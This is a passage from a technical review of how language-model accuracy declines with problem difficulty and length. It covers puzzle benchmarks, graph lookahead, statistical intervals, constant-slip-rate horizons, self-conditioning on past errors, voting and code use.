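| 6 | 63 | 48 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 120 |

In Checker Jumping, each of the n red checkers has to pass each of the n blue ones, which takes n² jumps. Together the checkers have to travel 2n(n + 1) cells, and the jumps cover 2n² of them. The remaining 2n cells take one slide each, so the total is n² + 2n moves. Checker Jumping takes more moves than Tower of Hanoi up to n = 5, and fewer from n = 6. But the 2025 study showed that different puzzles can't be ranked by difficulty using their number of moves.

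A problem can also be harder because it has more options at each step. Tower of Hanoi never has more than three legal moves at any step. In River Crossing with five pairs and a boat for three, the first crossing has 10 + 45 + 120 = 175 possible loads before the safety rule excludes any.

Difficulty also depends on how many constraints affect one another. In Boolean satisfiability, a formula consists of clauses, each of which lists a few conditions and requires at least one to hold. Random formulas with three conditions per clause are hardest at about 4.26 clauses per variable. With far fewer clauses, most formulas have many solutions, and with far more, contradictions are easy to find. A researcher who keeps adding clauses would therefore make the problems harder at first and then easier.

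Problems with the same number of steps can also differ in how much each step depends on earlier ones. Ten separate sums of two numbers and a running total of 11 numbers both take ten additions. An error in one of the separate sums affects only that sum, but an early error in the running total makes every later value wrong.

Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, show how several of these properties can combine. They trained small networks on puzzles of sizes 1 to 7 and tested them on sizes 8 to 10. The best network solved 81% of the larger Blocks World puzzles, but none of the networks solved any River Crossing puzzle of any size. In Blocks World, the solution length grows in proportion to the puzzle size, and checking a move requires looking only at the top of a stack, whereas checking a move in River Crossing requires looking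 at everyone on both banks. These networks had at most 124 million parameters and wrote no reasoning, so the result provides little evidence about where a reasoning model would fail.

The last kind of difficulty is distance from the training data, which depends on the model as well as the problem. In *NOLLI*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) built a cipher puzzle in English and another in Korean, and adjusted both until Gemini 3 Flash solved about half of each. DeepSeek V4 Flash then solved 74.3% of the English puzzles and 5.7% of the Korean ones, while GPT-5.5 solved over 93% of both. The Korean version requires the model to split syllables into letters and recombine them, so unfamiliar text may not fully explain the gap. Still, no formula based on the puzzle alone could predict that the two versions would be about equally hard for one model and differ so much in difficulty for another.

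### Lookahead and branching as separate parameters

In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) varied search depth and breadth separately. They gave models a shuffled list of one-way links between numbered nodes and asked for a path from a start node to a goal. Path length is a poor measure of difficulty here, because a chain with no branches requires no choices, however long it is.

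They instead used lookahead, written L, which is the number of rounds of search needed to know which first step is right. Each round extends every remaining route by one link. Suppose the start node, node 5, leads to nodes 3 and 4. Node 3 leads to node 6, which is the goal, and node 4 leads to node 1. After one round the search has reached nodes 3 and 4, and either could be right. The second round reaches node 6 through node 3, so L is 2. On an unbranched chain L is always 1. The second parameter, B, is the number of links leaving the start node, which is 2 in this example.

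Existing tests involve very little search. On the hard part of NLGraph, an earlier benchmark, o3-mini found a correct path 99% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 96% of the time. The graphs have at least 26 nodes, but they are so densely connected that the average lookahead is below 2.

The new generator builds one correct route of length L and B − 1 wrong branches of about the same length, then adds extra nodes and shuffles the numbering. It discards a graph if there is a second route to the goal or a shorter one. Rameshkumar and colleagues made ten graphs for each pair of L and B values, with L from 2 to 800 and B set to 2, 4, 8 or 16.

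Accuracy fell abruptly to zero for every model. The reasoning models reached zero at lookaheads of roughly 100 to 200, and at smaller lookaheads when there were more branches. The full o3 model, tested only at lookaheads of 300 and 512, scored 10% with two branches and zero with more. The reasoning models rarely hit the token limit.

Raising either B or L also lengthens the list of links, because each graph needs at least 1 + B × L nodes. With L = 100, two branches require at least 201 nodes and 16 branches require at least 1,601. Part of the effect of branching may therefore come from longer prompts. Comparing graphs of equal size, such as L = 800 with two branches and L = 100 with 16, would help to separate the effect of branching from that of prompt length.

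The length of the list does seem to matter. On unbranched chains, where the model only has to follow the links, accuracy was higher but still fell at large depths. When the prompt listed the links in the order of the path, all the models were nearly perfect. Rameshkumar and colleagues take this as further evidence that the models are limited by reasoning rather than by tokens. A narrower reading is that the models could write out a long path but had trouble finding the next link in a long shuffled list.

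They also read 40 failed traces from DeepSeek-R1. Half ended with the claim that no path existed, and the other half ended with a wrong path. Some traces contain more than one type of error.

| Error in the trace | Claimed there was no path (of 20) | Gave a wrong path (of 20) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overlooked a necessary link partway along | 15 | 13 |
| Overlooked a branch at the start node | 5 | 3 |
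| Invented a link | 2 | 16 |

After overlooking a link, the model usually continued correctly along the wrong branch. These oversights look like execution errors, since the model was searching sensibly but misread the list. However, the 20 "no path" traces came from graphs with lookaheads of 300 or more, which produced hardly any successful traces for comparison. Successful traces on smaller graphs may contain the same errors, followed by a recovery.

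In a second version of the task, the researchers turned each link into a sentence with invented words, such as "If someone is cetgu, they are imuack", and asked only for the next step of a proof. Accuracy now fell at lookaheads of about 16 to 32, levelling off near one half with two branches and one quarter with four, the same as random guessing. So 50% accuracy on a two-branch problem may mean that the model can't do the task at all. A common correction is (p − 1/B) / (1 − 1/B), where p is the measured accuracy and B is the number of branches. With two branches, it turns 50% into zero and 75% into 50%.

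Rameshkumar and colleagues measured lookahead in large real-world graphs to find out how often such difficult cases occur. In a graph of facts from Wikidata and in a pool of 24 other datasets, a lookahead of 100 is at the 99th percentile, so nearly all pairs of nodes are below the drop. If each line of a published proof counts as one step of lookahead, between a quarter and a half of the proofs are above the drop, since the median length is 16 lines and the 75th percentile is 32. But a 32-line proof doesn't necessarily require 32 rounds of search, and the graph figures count all pairs of nodes equally, including pairs nobody would ask about.

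### Nine puzzles and the steepest point

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* applies one difficulty scale of five or six levels to nine puzzles. Three are from the 2025 study, which used four, and the other six are satisfiability, letter-for-digit arithmetic, graph colouring, water jugs, Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. It tests six models, including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

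The models failed at very different levels. GPT-5 Pro solved satisfiability problems up to level 6, while most of the others failed from level 3. Only DeepSeek V3.2 solved the Rubik's Cube at level 6. Only two models passed level 1 in Sudoku, so its easiest level is too hard to show where most models begin to fail. Averaged across all models and problems, performance dropped most between levels 3 and 4.

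The study defines the collapse threshold as the complexity level at which accuracy changes fastest:

λ* = argmax |dAcc(λ)/dλ|

Here λ is the complexity parameter and Acc(λ) is the success rate. Five levels don't give a smooth curve to differentiate, so in practice this means choosing the largest of the four differences between adjacent levels. The result depends on how the researchers spaced the levels, since a wide gap between two levels tends to produce a large drop.

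The location of the largest drop in accuracy is also very sensitive to chance. Suppose a model's true accuracies at five levels are 95%, 85%, 60%, 30% and 10%. The largest drop is 30 points, between levels 3 and 4, and the next largest is 25 points, between levels 2 and 3. With 25 attempts per level, the difference between those two measured drops has a standard error of about 23 points, while the true difference is only 5. The smaller drop would measure as the larger one about four times in ten. The paper doesn't give the number of attempts per level, and it summarizes thresholds using a different quantity, the highest level that a model solves reliably.

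The paper recommends that future work estimate breakpoints with their uncertainty, for example by fitting line segments to the accuracy curve. Another option is to fit an S-shaped curve to the accuracy at all levels and report the difficulty level where it crosses 50%, with an interval. That estimate uses every attempt instead of depending on two neighbouring levels.

### How many attempts each level needs

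If a model succeeds in 20 of 25 attempts, its measured accuracy is 80%, but the true success rate could be quite different. The Wilson score interval gives a range of plausible values:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured accuracy, n is the number of attempts, and z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 20 successes in 25 attempts, the interval is 0.61 to 0.91.

| Attempts | Range if 80% succeed | Range if none succeed |
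| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.49 to 0.94 | 0 to 0.28 |
| 25 | 0.61 to 0.91 | 0 to 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.71 to 0.87 | 0 to 0.04 |
| 400 | 0.76 to 0.84 | 0 to 0.01 |

Halving the width of the range takes about four times as many attempts. The last column matters for claims of collapse, because a model that fails all ten attempts might still succeed more than a quarter of the time over many more attempts. Neighbouring levels can also be hard to tell apart. With 25 attempts at each level, a fall from 20 successes to 14 is a drop of 24 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 25 points.

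The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. This is reasonable for Tower of Hanoi, which has only one standard instance at each size. When a puzzle has many instances at each size, some instances are easier than others, and repeated attempts at the same one tend to have the same outcome. Suppose a researcher runs a model five times on each of five instances, and the correlation between attempts at the same instance is 0.5. The usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3, so the 25 attempts give about as much information as eight independent ones.

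### Finding the mixed-success band

A researcher can locate the band by having the model make a few attempts at widely spaced difficulty levels, then adding levels and attempts where accuracy starts to fall. There are two published rules for deciding which results to keep.

The rule from Sourav and Balwani keeps levels with accuracy between 30% and 90%. *How Language Models Fail* (Thoria, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) uses failure rates between 15% and 60%, or accuracy between 40% and 85%. It also requires that a detector based on token probabilities have an AUROC above 0.55. AUROC is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen failure a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

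When a model's accuracy is above the band, it produces too few failures to study. Thoria and colleagues excluded Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K because it failed on only about 15 of the 1,319 grade-school problems (1.1%). When accuracy is below the band, the model usually fails, so a failed trace may not stand out from the rest. Llama-3.1-8B failed on 63.4% of a set of graduate-level science questions, and the detector's AUROC on that set was 0.40, which is worse than guessing.

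The exact cut-offs depend on how many attempts a researcher can run. Collecting 30 failures takes about 60 attempts at 50% accuracy, 300 at 90% and 1,000 at 97%. A well-funded study could use problems with accuracy above either band.

Another problem is that the minimum AUROC selects cases partly by their result. If a study drops the cases where token probabilities don't predict failure, the remaining cases can't show how often token probabilities do predict it. The paper also states the rule inconsistently. The main text excludes a case if its failure rate is outside the range and its AUROC is too low, whereas the appendix requires every case to satisfy both conditions. A case with a 10% failure rate and an AUROC of 0.7 would be kept under the main text's rule but excluded under the appendix's.

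The definition of failure also affects which difficulty levels fall in the band. Sourav and Balwani count truncated, looping and unreadable responses separately from complete wrong answers. Otherwise, a level could seem to have a useful mixture of outcomes when the model was mostly getting the answer format wrong.

Comparing successful and failed traces can still be unfair when accuracy is within the band. A model can score 50% on a set of problems by always solving one half and never solving the other. Its successful and failed traces would then come from different problems, so any difference between the traces might reflect the problems themselves. This could affect Thoria and colleagues' results, because they used one attempt per problem. Comparing repeated attempts at the same problem avoids this, provided that some succeed and some fail.

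Choi and colleagues set difficulty levels by model accuracy. They chose targets of 75%, 50% and 25%, each within ten points, and adjusted the puzzle generators until Gemini 3 Flash hit them on 100 puzzles. In 7 of the 15 puzzle types, structural size didn't increase from the easy level to the hard one. In a check on fresh puzzles, 20 of 24 levels stayed within their target ranges, and the other four missed by at most seven points. Some misses are expected because the standard error at 50% accuracy with 100 puzzles is five points.

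This method produces a usable band quickly, but only for the reference model. It may also change different features of the puzzle from one level to the next, so the levels are less useful for finding out what made the problems harder.

### Human ratings and familiar problems

Mathematics benchmarks usually come with difficulty ratings meant for people. These don't always match what is hard for models, as the two years of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination showed. Rated problems also differ in topic and method, so the rules can change from one level to the next. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that reasoning steps that propose a hypothesis are more common at higher ratings and in longer traces. The finding doesn't identify which feature of the problems is responsible for the increase.

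The name of a difficulty level can suggest that people rated the problems when they didn't. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (Berdoz et al., 2026) sets difficulty by grid size and the density of clues, but calls its levels "Trivial", "Human easy", "Human normal" and "Human hard".

Published problems may also have appeared in the training data, which is called contamination. A generator can keep producing new instances, but the training data may still include the method for solving them, as it does for Tower of Hanoi. Contamination may also vary across difficulty levels, as Shojaee and colleagues suspected for River Crossing. Accuracy could then drop at the level where published examples run out, even if the larger puzzles need no new skill.

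### Why trace length is a poor measure of difficulty

Using trace length as the difficulty scale assumes that a model writes more when a problem is harder. *Performative Thinking?* (Palod, Stechly and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. It measured difficulty by the number of operations that A*, a standard path-finding algorithm, needs to solve each maze.

One study trained a model of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each paired with a record of the steps the A* search algorithm took to solve it. The model found a valid path in 80% of new mazes from the same generator, and the length of its reasoning trace on those mazes roughly followed the length of the A* record. This relationship disappeared on mazes from a different generator. The model solved only 5 of 100 grids with no walls, and on some of the easiest of these it kept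 writing until it reached the limit of 32,000 tokens.

Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length reflects how close a problem is to the training data rather than how much computation it requires. Their experiment shows clearly that trace length doesn't always match the computation required, but it is weaker evidence about commercial reasoning models. Their small model was trained on only one type of maze, which looks nothing like an open grid. Commercial models are much larger, learn from far more varied data and get further training on whether their answers are correct.

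*Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in a model trained to adjust the length of its reasoning about images. The model wrote least on easy problems and most on hard ones. But the paper counts a problem as easy if both this model and a comparison model solved it, and as hard if both failed. If wrong answers tend to come with longer traces for any reason, the "hard" group will have longer traces because of how it was defined.

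Even where trace length is related to difficulty, the relationship can reverse. In the path-finding study, token use rose with lookahead up to a middle level and then fell, as it had on the puzzles of Shojaee and colleagues. A trace of a given length could therefore come from a moderately easy problem or from one far beyond the model's range. A difficulty scale has to be based on the problem itself or on measured accuracy, and trace length can then be compared between successes and failures.

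### Where the band lies for newer models

As models improve, the mixed-success band moves to larger problems. In multiplication, GPT-4's band in 2023 included three-digit numbers. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 always succeeded with numbers of up to six digits and almost always failed above 12, so its band was somewhere in between. Researchers can make generated problems harder by adding digits, but a fixed benchmark like GSM8K has no harder level. A 9-billion-parameter open model now solves almost all of GSM8K.

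Strong models also outgrow levels that researchers tuned for weaker ones. GPT-5.5 averaged 84.9% over all of NOLLI and 95.3% on the English cipher.

Li and colleagues tested newer models on *Codoku*, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol. The models worked as agents that could run code, call the checker and revise their answers. The large puzzles had code 3.4 times as long as the small ones and 6.3 times as many blanks. Each model solved between 39% and 77% of the small puzzles, and the best model solved 54% of the large ones. Both sizes therefore gave a useful mix of successes and failures for the best models, even with tools.

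Repeated attempts at long tasks like these are expensive. Each attempt could use up to an hour, 128 model requests and $15. At the full $15, 25 attempts at each of five levels would cost $1,875 per model. Li and colleagues ran each model once on each of the 300 puzzles, which is enough to estimate accuracy at each size but not to compare a model's successful and failed attempts at the same puzzle.

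## Telling accumulated slips from a failure to reason

Accuracy can fall as a task gets longer even if the model knows the method and follows it equally well throughout, because a small chance of a slip at each step adds up. Before reading any traces, researchers can calculate how much of the fall such slips would produce and how much is left to explain.

### What a constant slip rate predicts

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and a single mistake ruins the attempt. The model then completes two steps with probability p × p, and t steps with probability pᵗ. The horizon length, H, is the number of steps at which this probability falls to a chosen level s. Setting pᵗ = s and taking logarithms gives t ln p = ln s, so

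H = ln s / ln p

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) derives this formula and usually sets s to one half. A model that gets 99.9% of steps right then has a horizon of ln 0.5 / ln 0.999, or about 693 steps. On the Tower of Hanoi, this model would do as follows.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 127 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 255 | 0.77 |
| 9 | 511 | 0.60 |
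| 10 | 1,023 | 0.36 |
| 11 | 2,047 | 0.13 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 0.02 |

Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the chance of success, for example from 0.60 to 0.36 and then to 0.13. A plot of success rate against the number of disks therefore looks like a collapse, even though the model is as reliable on move 4,000 as on move 1.

When the per-step accuracy p is close to 1, the 50% horizon is about 0.69 / (1 − p) steps, so cutting the slip rate to a tenth makes the horizon ten times longer. At 99% accuracy the horizon is 69 steps, and at 99.99% it is about 6,930. Sinha and colleagues use this to argue that progress can look slow on short tests while the length of task a model can finish grows quickly. On the Tower of Hanoi, however, a tenfold longer horizon adds only three or four disks.

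The results of Shojaee and colleagues don't fit a constant slip rate well. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50. If half of all attempts had gone wrong by move 45, a constant rate would give about 62% success on the 31 moves of a five-disk tower, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved five-disk towers almost perfectly. Small slips could still explain the failures, but their rate would have to change with the size of the puzzle or the position in the solution.

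### Checking whether the rate stays constant

The simplest check is to plot the logarithm of accuracy against the number of steps. A constant slip rate gives a straight line, because ln pᵗ = t ln p, where p is the probability of getting each step right and t is the number of steps. If the line bends downward, later steps are failing more often than earlier ones, or longer problems have harder steps.

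When the record shows each step, the hazard is a better check. It is the chance of an error at a given step among attempts with no error so far. Suppose each of 1,000 attempts has a 0.001 chance of a slip at each step. About 95 make their first error in the first 100 steps, and only about 39 do so between steps 901 and 1,000. The hazard is the same throughout, but fewer attempts fail late because only about 406 are still error-free after step 900.

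*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) measured hazards separately for different parts of one task. Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched off, processed a ledger of 400 records, one per message. For each record it had to write a running count, copy a code in capitals and add two numbers, or report a duplicate if the code had appeared before. Across 20 runs, the hazard for duplicate recognition rose from 0.0019 per step in the first half to 0.011 in the second. The running count had no errors in 8,000 steps, a difference that a single score for the whole task would have hidden.

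The hazard rose because the model had more to remember at later steps, not because it became worse at the same job. When a code had last appeared 5 or 40 steps earlier, the model missed 7 of 120 duplicates before step 200 and 4 of 100 after it. Some of the extra errors were missed duplicates of codes that had last appeared 150 or 300 steps earlier, and most such duplicates can only occur late in a run. The rest were false alarms on new codes, which rose from 1 in 3,860 to 39 in 3,740.

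### A task with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues wanted to measure execution errors alone, so they designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. In each turn, the model receives one or more words and must reply with the sum of the values of all the words so far. For example, if the first turn contains "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the answer is 57. If the second turn contains "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32), the answer is −39.

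The words determine each step and the dictionary supplies the facts, so the model only has to look up the values and add them. With one word per turn and no written reasoning, all but the two 4-billion-parameter models of the seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant 99% success rate per turn would have taken 69 turns to reach that point.

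Larger models stayed accurate for more steps, although the task requires no extra knowledge and the smaller models could do a single step. The models were nearly perfect when they only had to look up values or only had to add two numbers. Their accuracy declined slowly when they had to keep a running total of numbers given directly, and faster when they also had to look up the numbers. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the models have difficulty keeping track of a changing total while doing other work.

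They also apply this conclusion to the 2025 puzzle study, arguing that models that follow the correct procedure for many moves must know the plan, so their later failures are execution errors. This fits the finding that giving models the Tower of Hanoi algorithm didn't help. Their argument is less convincing for River Crossing, where models failed after a few moves and may never have found a valid order.

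### Mistakes in the history cause more mistakes

In the running-sum task, accuracy per turn fell as the run went on. This measure counts a turn as correct if the model adds the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so carrying over wrong totals can't explain the decline. The text may have become too long for the model to use well, or the model's earlier mistakes may have made new ones more likely.

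Sinha and colleagues separated these explanations by replacing the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measuring accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than on the first turn even with an error-free history, so length mattered. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, although the history stayed the same length. They call this effect self-conditioning.

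Increasing model size helped with only one of the two problems. With a correct history, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were almost perfect at turn 100, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy. A likely reason is that language models learn to continue text in the same pattern, so a history full of wrong sums makes another wrong sum more likely.

More recent experiments have found similar effects. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) varied the share of correct statements in a model's earlier output and found that this affected the accuracy of what came next. Longer outputs also lowered accuracy when that share stayed the same. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested small models that call software tools. Once a failed call and its error message were in the transcript, all six models became more likely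 to write the same call again. When the models always chose the most probable token, they wrote that exact call in 19% of cases, compared with none before it was in the transcript. Most of the effect came from the presence of the call itself, regardless of the message that followed it.

A mistake can also persist without causing any new slips. At about step 100 of the ledger task, Serval added 10 to the running count in the model's history. In all 20 runs the model kept counting correctly from the wrong number and never returned to the true count. Sinha and colleagues' measure would score all these later steps as correct. When each message began with the true count, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps.

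Enabling thinking removed self-conditioning in Qwen3 models on the running-sum task. Their accuracy at turn 100 was about the same whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, may make the models less likely to continue a pattern. The software also deletes the thinking from earlier turns, so the model works on each turn afresh. Asking Gemma3 models to reason step by step did not remove self-conditioning.

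This result shows that thinking models can ignore wrong answers from earlier turns. The experiment didn't test whether a model's mistakes within one long reasoning trace, which remain in its context, make further mistakes more likely.

### How far models got in 2025

Sinha and colleagues also measured the largest number of words a model could handle in one turn while still giving the right sum at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could handle no more than six words. With thinking, models differed widely. The last column below converts each result into a slip rate, assuming that the rate is constant.

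| Model (2025) | Steps at 80% success | Implied slip rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,750 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,940 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,720 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

These figures aren't comparable with horizons measured at 50%. If the slip rate is constant, the 50% horizon is about 3.1 times as long (ln 0.5 / ln 0.8), or roughly 6,760 steps for GPT-5. The figures are also rough because cost limited the strongest models to 20 to 50 attempts each.

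A list of numbers doesn't have to be added in order, so a network could in principle take a shortcut that isn't available in a sequential task. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a chain of small matrix multiplications. The pattern was similar. Without written reasoning, the models couldn't multiply even two matrices, and thinking helped a lot.

The accuracy of late-2026 models still declines as sequences get longer. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing programs that simulate events in a three-dimensional world. On one task, GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth as high at 13 steps as on short sequences. Its scores declined least when it worked through Codex CLI, a coding agent. Planning and execution both get harder as the benchmark's sequences grow, so the decline in scores alone doesn't show which one is failing.

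### A formula with two parameters

In *A model of errors in transformers*, Suvrat Raju and Praneeth Netrapalli propose that small random slips cause the Hanoi collapse. They start from attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next one, and don't assume that steps fail independently. In a repetitive task, each step depends on only a few tokens, such as two digits and a carry. If the network's parameters are slightly off, it also gives some weight to irrelevant tokens, and these small errors add up as the text grows.

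They make four assumptions:

- On a given task, the language model behaves like a small network whose parameters differ slightly from those of one that never makes a mistake.
- It produces a wrong token when its accumulated error exceeds a threshold.
- Across different inputs, the components of the largest error follow a normal distribution.
- The typical size of this error grows in proportion to c, the amount of material to process, such as the number of digits or moves.

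Accuracy is then the probability that the largest error stays below the threshold:

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here γ(s, x) is the integral of tˢ⁻¹e⁻ᵗ from 0 to x, and Γ(s) is the same integral taken to infinity. The parameter r measures the noise, and q is roughly the number of ways the output can go wrong. Both depend on the model and the prompt.

The formula is simplest when q = 2. Then Γ(1) = 1 and γ(1, x) = 1 − e⁻ˣ, so accuracy is 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). The table uses r = 0.0001 and compares this accuracy with the accuracy under a constant slip rate, chosen so that the two match at c = 100.

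| c | Two-parameter formula | Constant slip rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 200 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| 400 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| 1,600 | 0.004 | 0.0007 |

Under the formula, accuracy stays high for longer and then falls more steeply, which is closer to what people mean by a collapse. The derivation doesn't assume that the model loses the method or stops working through the problem.

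At very large c, the order reverses, and the formula predicts more successes than a constant slip rate does. When x is small, γ(s, x) is approximately xˢ/s. Substituting s = q/2 and x = q/(2rc²) shows that accuracy is proportional to c⁻ᵠ. The paper's main text gives an exponent twice as large, but the derivation in its appendix agrees with c⁻ᵠ. For q = 2, doubling c should therefore cut accuracy to about a quarter, not to the sixteenth that the main text's exponent implies.

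Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula with about 200,000 prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The eight tasks included reversing a list, multiplying by a fixed number, adding binary numbers and writing the first c moves of a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi. The Hanoi prompt gave a rule for finding which disk to move: write the move number in binary and find the position of the last 1, counting from the right. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, so the model should move disk 3. Accuracy still fell steeply as c grew. Because c counts moves rather than disks, the doubling of moves with each extra disk can't explain the fall.

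The formula fitted nearly every combination of model and task but failed completely for ordinary addition with Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose accuracy varied erratically with the length of the numbers. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model was using different methods at different lengths. When they told it to follow a digit-by-digit procedure, its accuracy fitted the formula. A smooth curve is therefore consistent with one method carried out imperfectly, while an erratic one may be a sign that the model is changing methods, which would be a planning problem.

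A good fit is weaker evidence for the proposed cause, because two adjustable parameters can match many S-shaped curves and the experiments didn't examine the networks' internal workings. The data also don't show how the errors accumulate. If the errors were uncorrelated, their typical combined size would grow with √c instead of c, and the √c version fitted equally well on average. Raju and Netrapalli prefer c because it gives smaller values of q, which are easier to interpret.

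In the theory's formula, randomness comes from differences between inputs, not from sampling. Taken literally, the theory predicts that a model with 63% accuracy at some length always succeeds on 63% of the inputs and always fails on the rest. Independent slips would instead give every input about a 63% chance of success. Researchers could test which description is closer to the truth by running the model repeatedly on the same inputs.

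Changing the prompt can also shift the whole curve. In one multiplication experiment, researchers prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash to treat each number as a polynomial, so that every digit carried a label for its place. Flash then did better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt. If the model had a fixed limit on its ability to combine operations, labeling the digits would not overcome it.

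### When voting works and when it can't

If slips are random, a program can reduce them by sampling each step several times and taking a vote. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) did this for a Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training. In each call, the model received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and had to return one move and the resulting position. The program kept sampling until one answer was three votes ahead of every other.

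If the correct answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong answer, it wins a vote with a required lead of k with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

For responses of ordinary length, the model's error rate was around one in 1,000. Without voting, a million steps at that rate would produce about 1,000 errors. With voting at k = 3, the error rate per step drops to about one in a billion, which gives the full run about a 99.9% chance of having no errors, and the actual run had none.

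The researchers also found that the error rate per step hardly changed as they added disks. So for this puzzle, a position from a large tower is no harder than one from a small tower, and ordinary attempts collapse because the model has to get so many moves right in a row. The experiment doesn't show that the model could have found the strategy, because every prompt included it. An outside program also passed the position from one call to the next.

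Voting works only if the samples don't all make the same mistake. In a test on 10,000 steps, Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice and found no step that it got wrong both times. In the full run, though, repeated errors on the same step were more common than chance would predict, especially in long or badly formatted responses. Once a response passed about 700 tokens, the error rate rose to around 10%. The program therefore discarded responses that were over 750 tokens or in the wrong format, but one step still needed 18 rounds of voting.

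A similar method has worked on a calculation that tolerates no errors. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) had a model work through MD5, a standard procedure that turns data into a short fingerprint, using 196 tool calls that each depended on earlier results. Repeated sampling made the individual operations reliable. Serval notes that the state-tracking errors there involved the round number, which the model had to remember, whereas in the ledger task, where the model wrote its count at every step, the count never slipped on its own.

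In the tests by Pushkin and Abbé, o4-mini's errors were spread fairly evenly over the moves of the Tower of Hanoi, but in Checker Jumping they were concentrated on a few steps that it usually got wrong. Voting makes a correct answer on these steps even less likely. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.4, it wins only 23% of the time when the winner needs a lead of three votes, and less than 2% of the time when the winner needs a lead of ten.

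The table shows how often GPT-5.2 finished Checker Jumping one move at a time, with voting, and with LEAD's eight-move lookahead.

| Checkers of each colour | One move per call | With voting | With lookahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

With voting, the model always succeeded at size 14, never at size 15, and nearly always at size 16. Neither a constant slip rate nor the two-parameter formula can produce that pattern, because both predict that accuracy falls steadily with length. Success here depends on whether a particular size includes a step that the model usually gets wrong.

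Different models also had trouble with largely different steps, so these steps are probably not hard for models in general. When o4-mini made a mistake, it had typically chosen the right move but left one red checker out of a long row of red checkers when writing out the new board, and GPT-5.2 added an extra blue one. Pushkin and Abbé connect this with language models' known weakness at copying long runs of identical symbols. They suggest numbering the checkers but didn't test this.

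An error can be systematic and still be an execution error. On the Tower of Hanoi, where each disk has its own number, most of o4-mini's errors came from choosing the wrong move. These count as execution errors here because the prompt specified how to choose moves.

On the hardest step of the 15-checker puzzle, GPT-5.2 was right half the time when it started from that position, but every time when it started two moves earlier and continued through the step. Having just written correct moves seems to have helped it write the next one. This helpful form of self-conditioning may explain why lookahead helps.

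### Letting the model run code

Code offers another way to separate the method from carrying it out. *Tool Building as a Path to "Superintelligence"* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) presents a benchmark in which the model reconstructs a hidden logical formula one term at a time. Each term is 1 if all its variables are 1, and 0 otherwise. The formula's output is 1 if an odd number of its terms are 1.

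The prompt gives the terms found so far and 32 examples, each with the variables' values and the formula's output. The model has to identify which three of 12 candidate variables are in the next term. It must first work out what the known terms contribute to each example's output and remove that contribution. If an example's output is 0 and an odd number of the known terms are 1, the new term must also be 1, so all three of its variables are 1. The variables that are 1 in every such example are the answer.

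The known terms alone give no information about the next one, and without them the examples look close to random. Exactly one of the 220 combinations is correct, so guessing succeeds 0.45% of the time. The number of known terms, called the depth, sets the difficulty.

Every prompt lists the earlier terms correctly, so mistakes can't carry over from one question to the next. Even so, in the September 2026 version of the study, the next-step accuracy of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.6 Sol at depths of 127 and 255 was close to zero without tools, and nearly perfect when they could run code.

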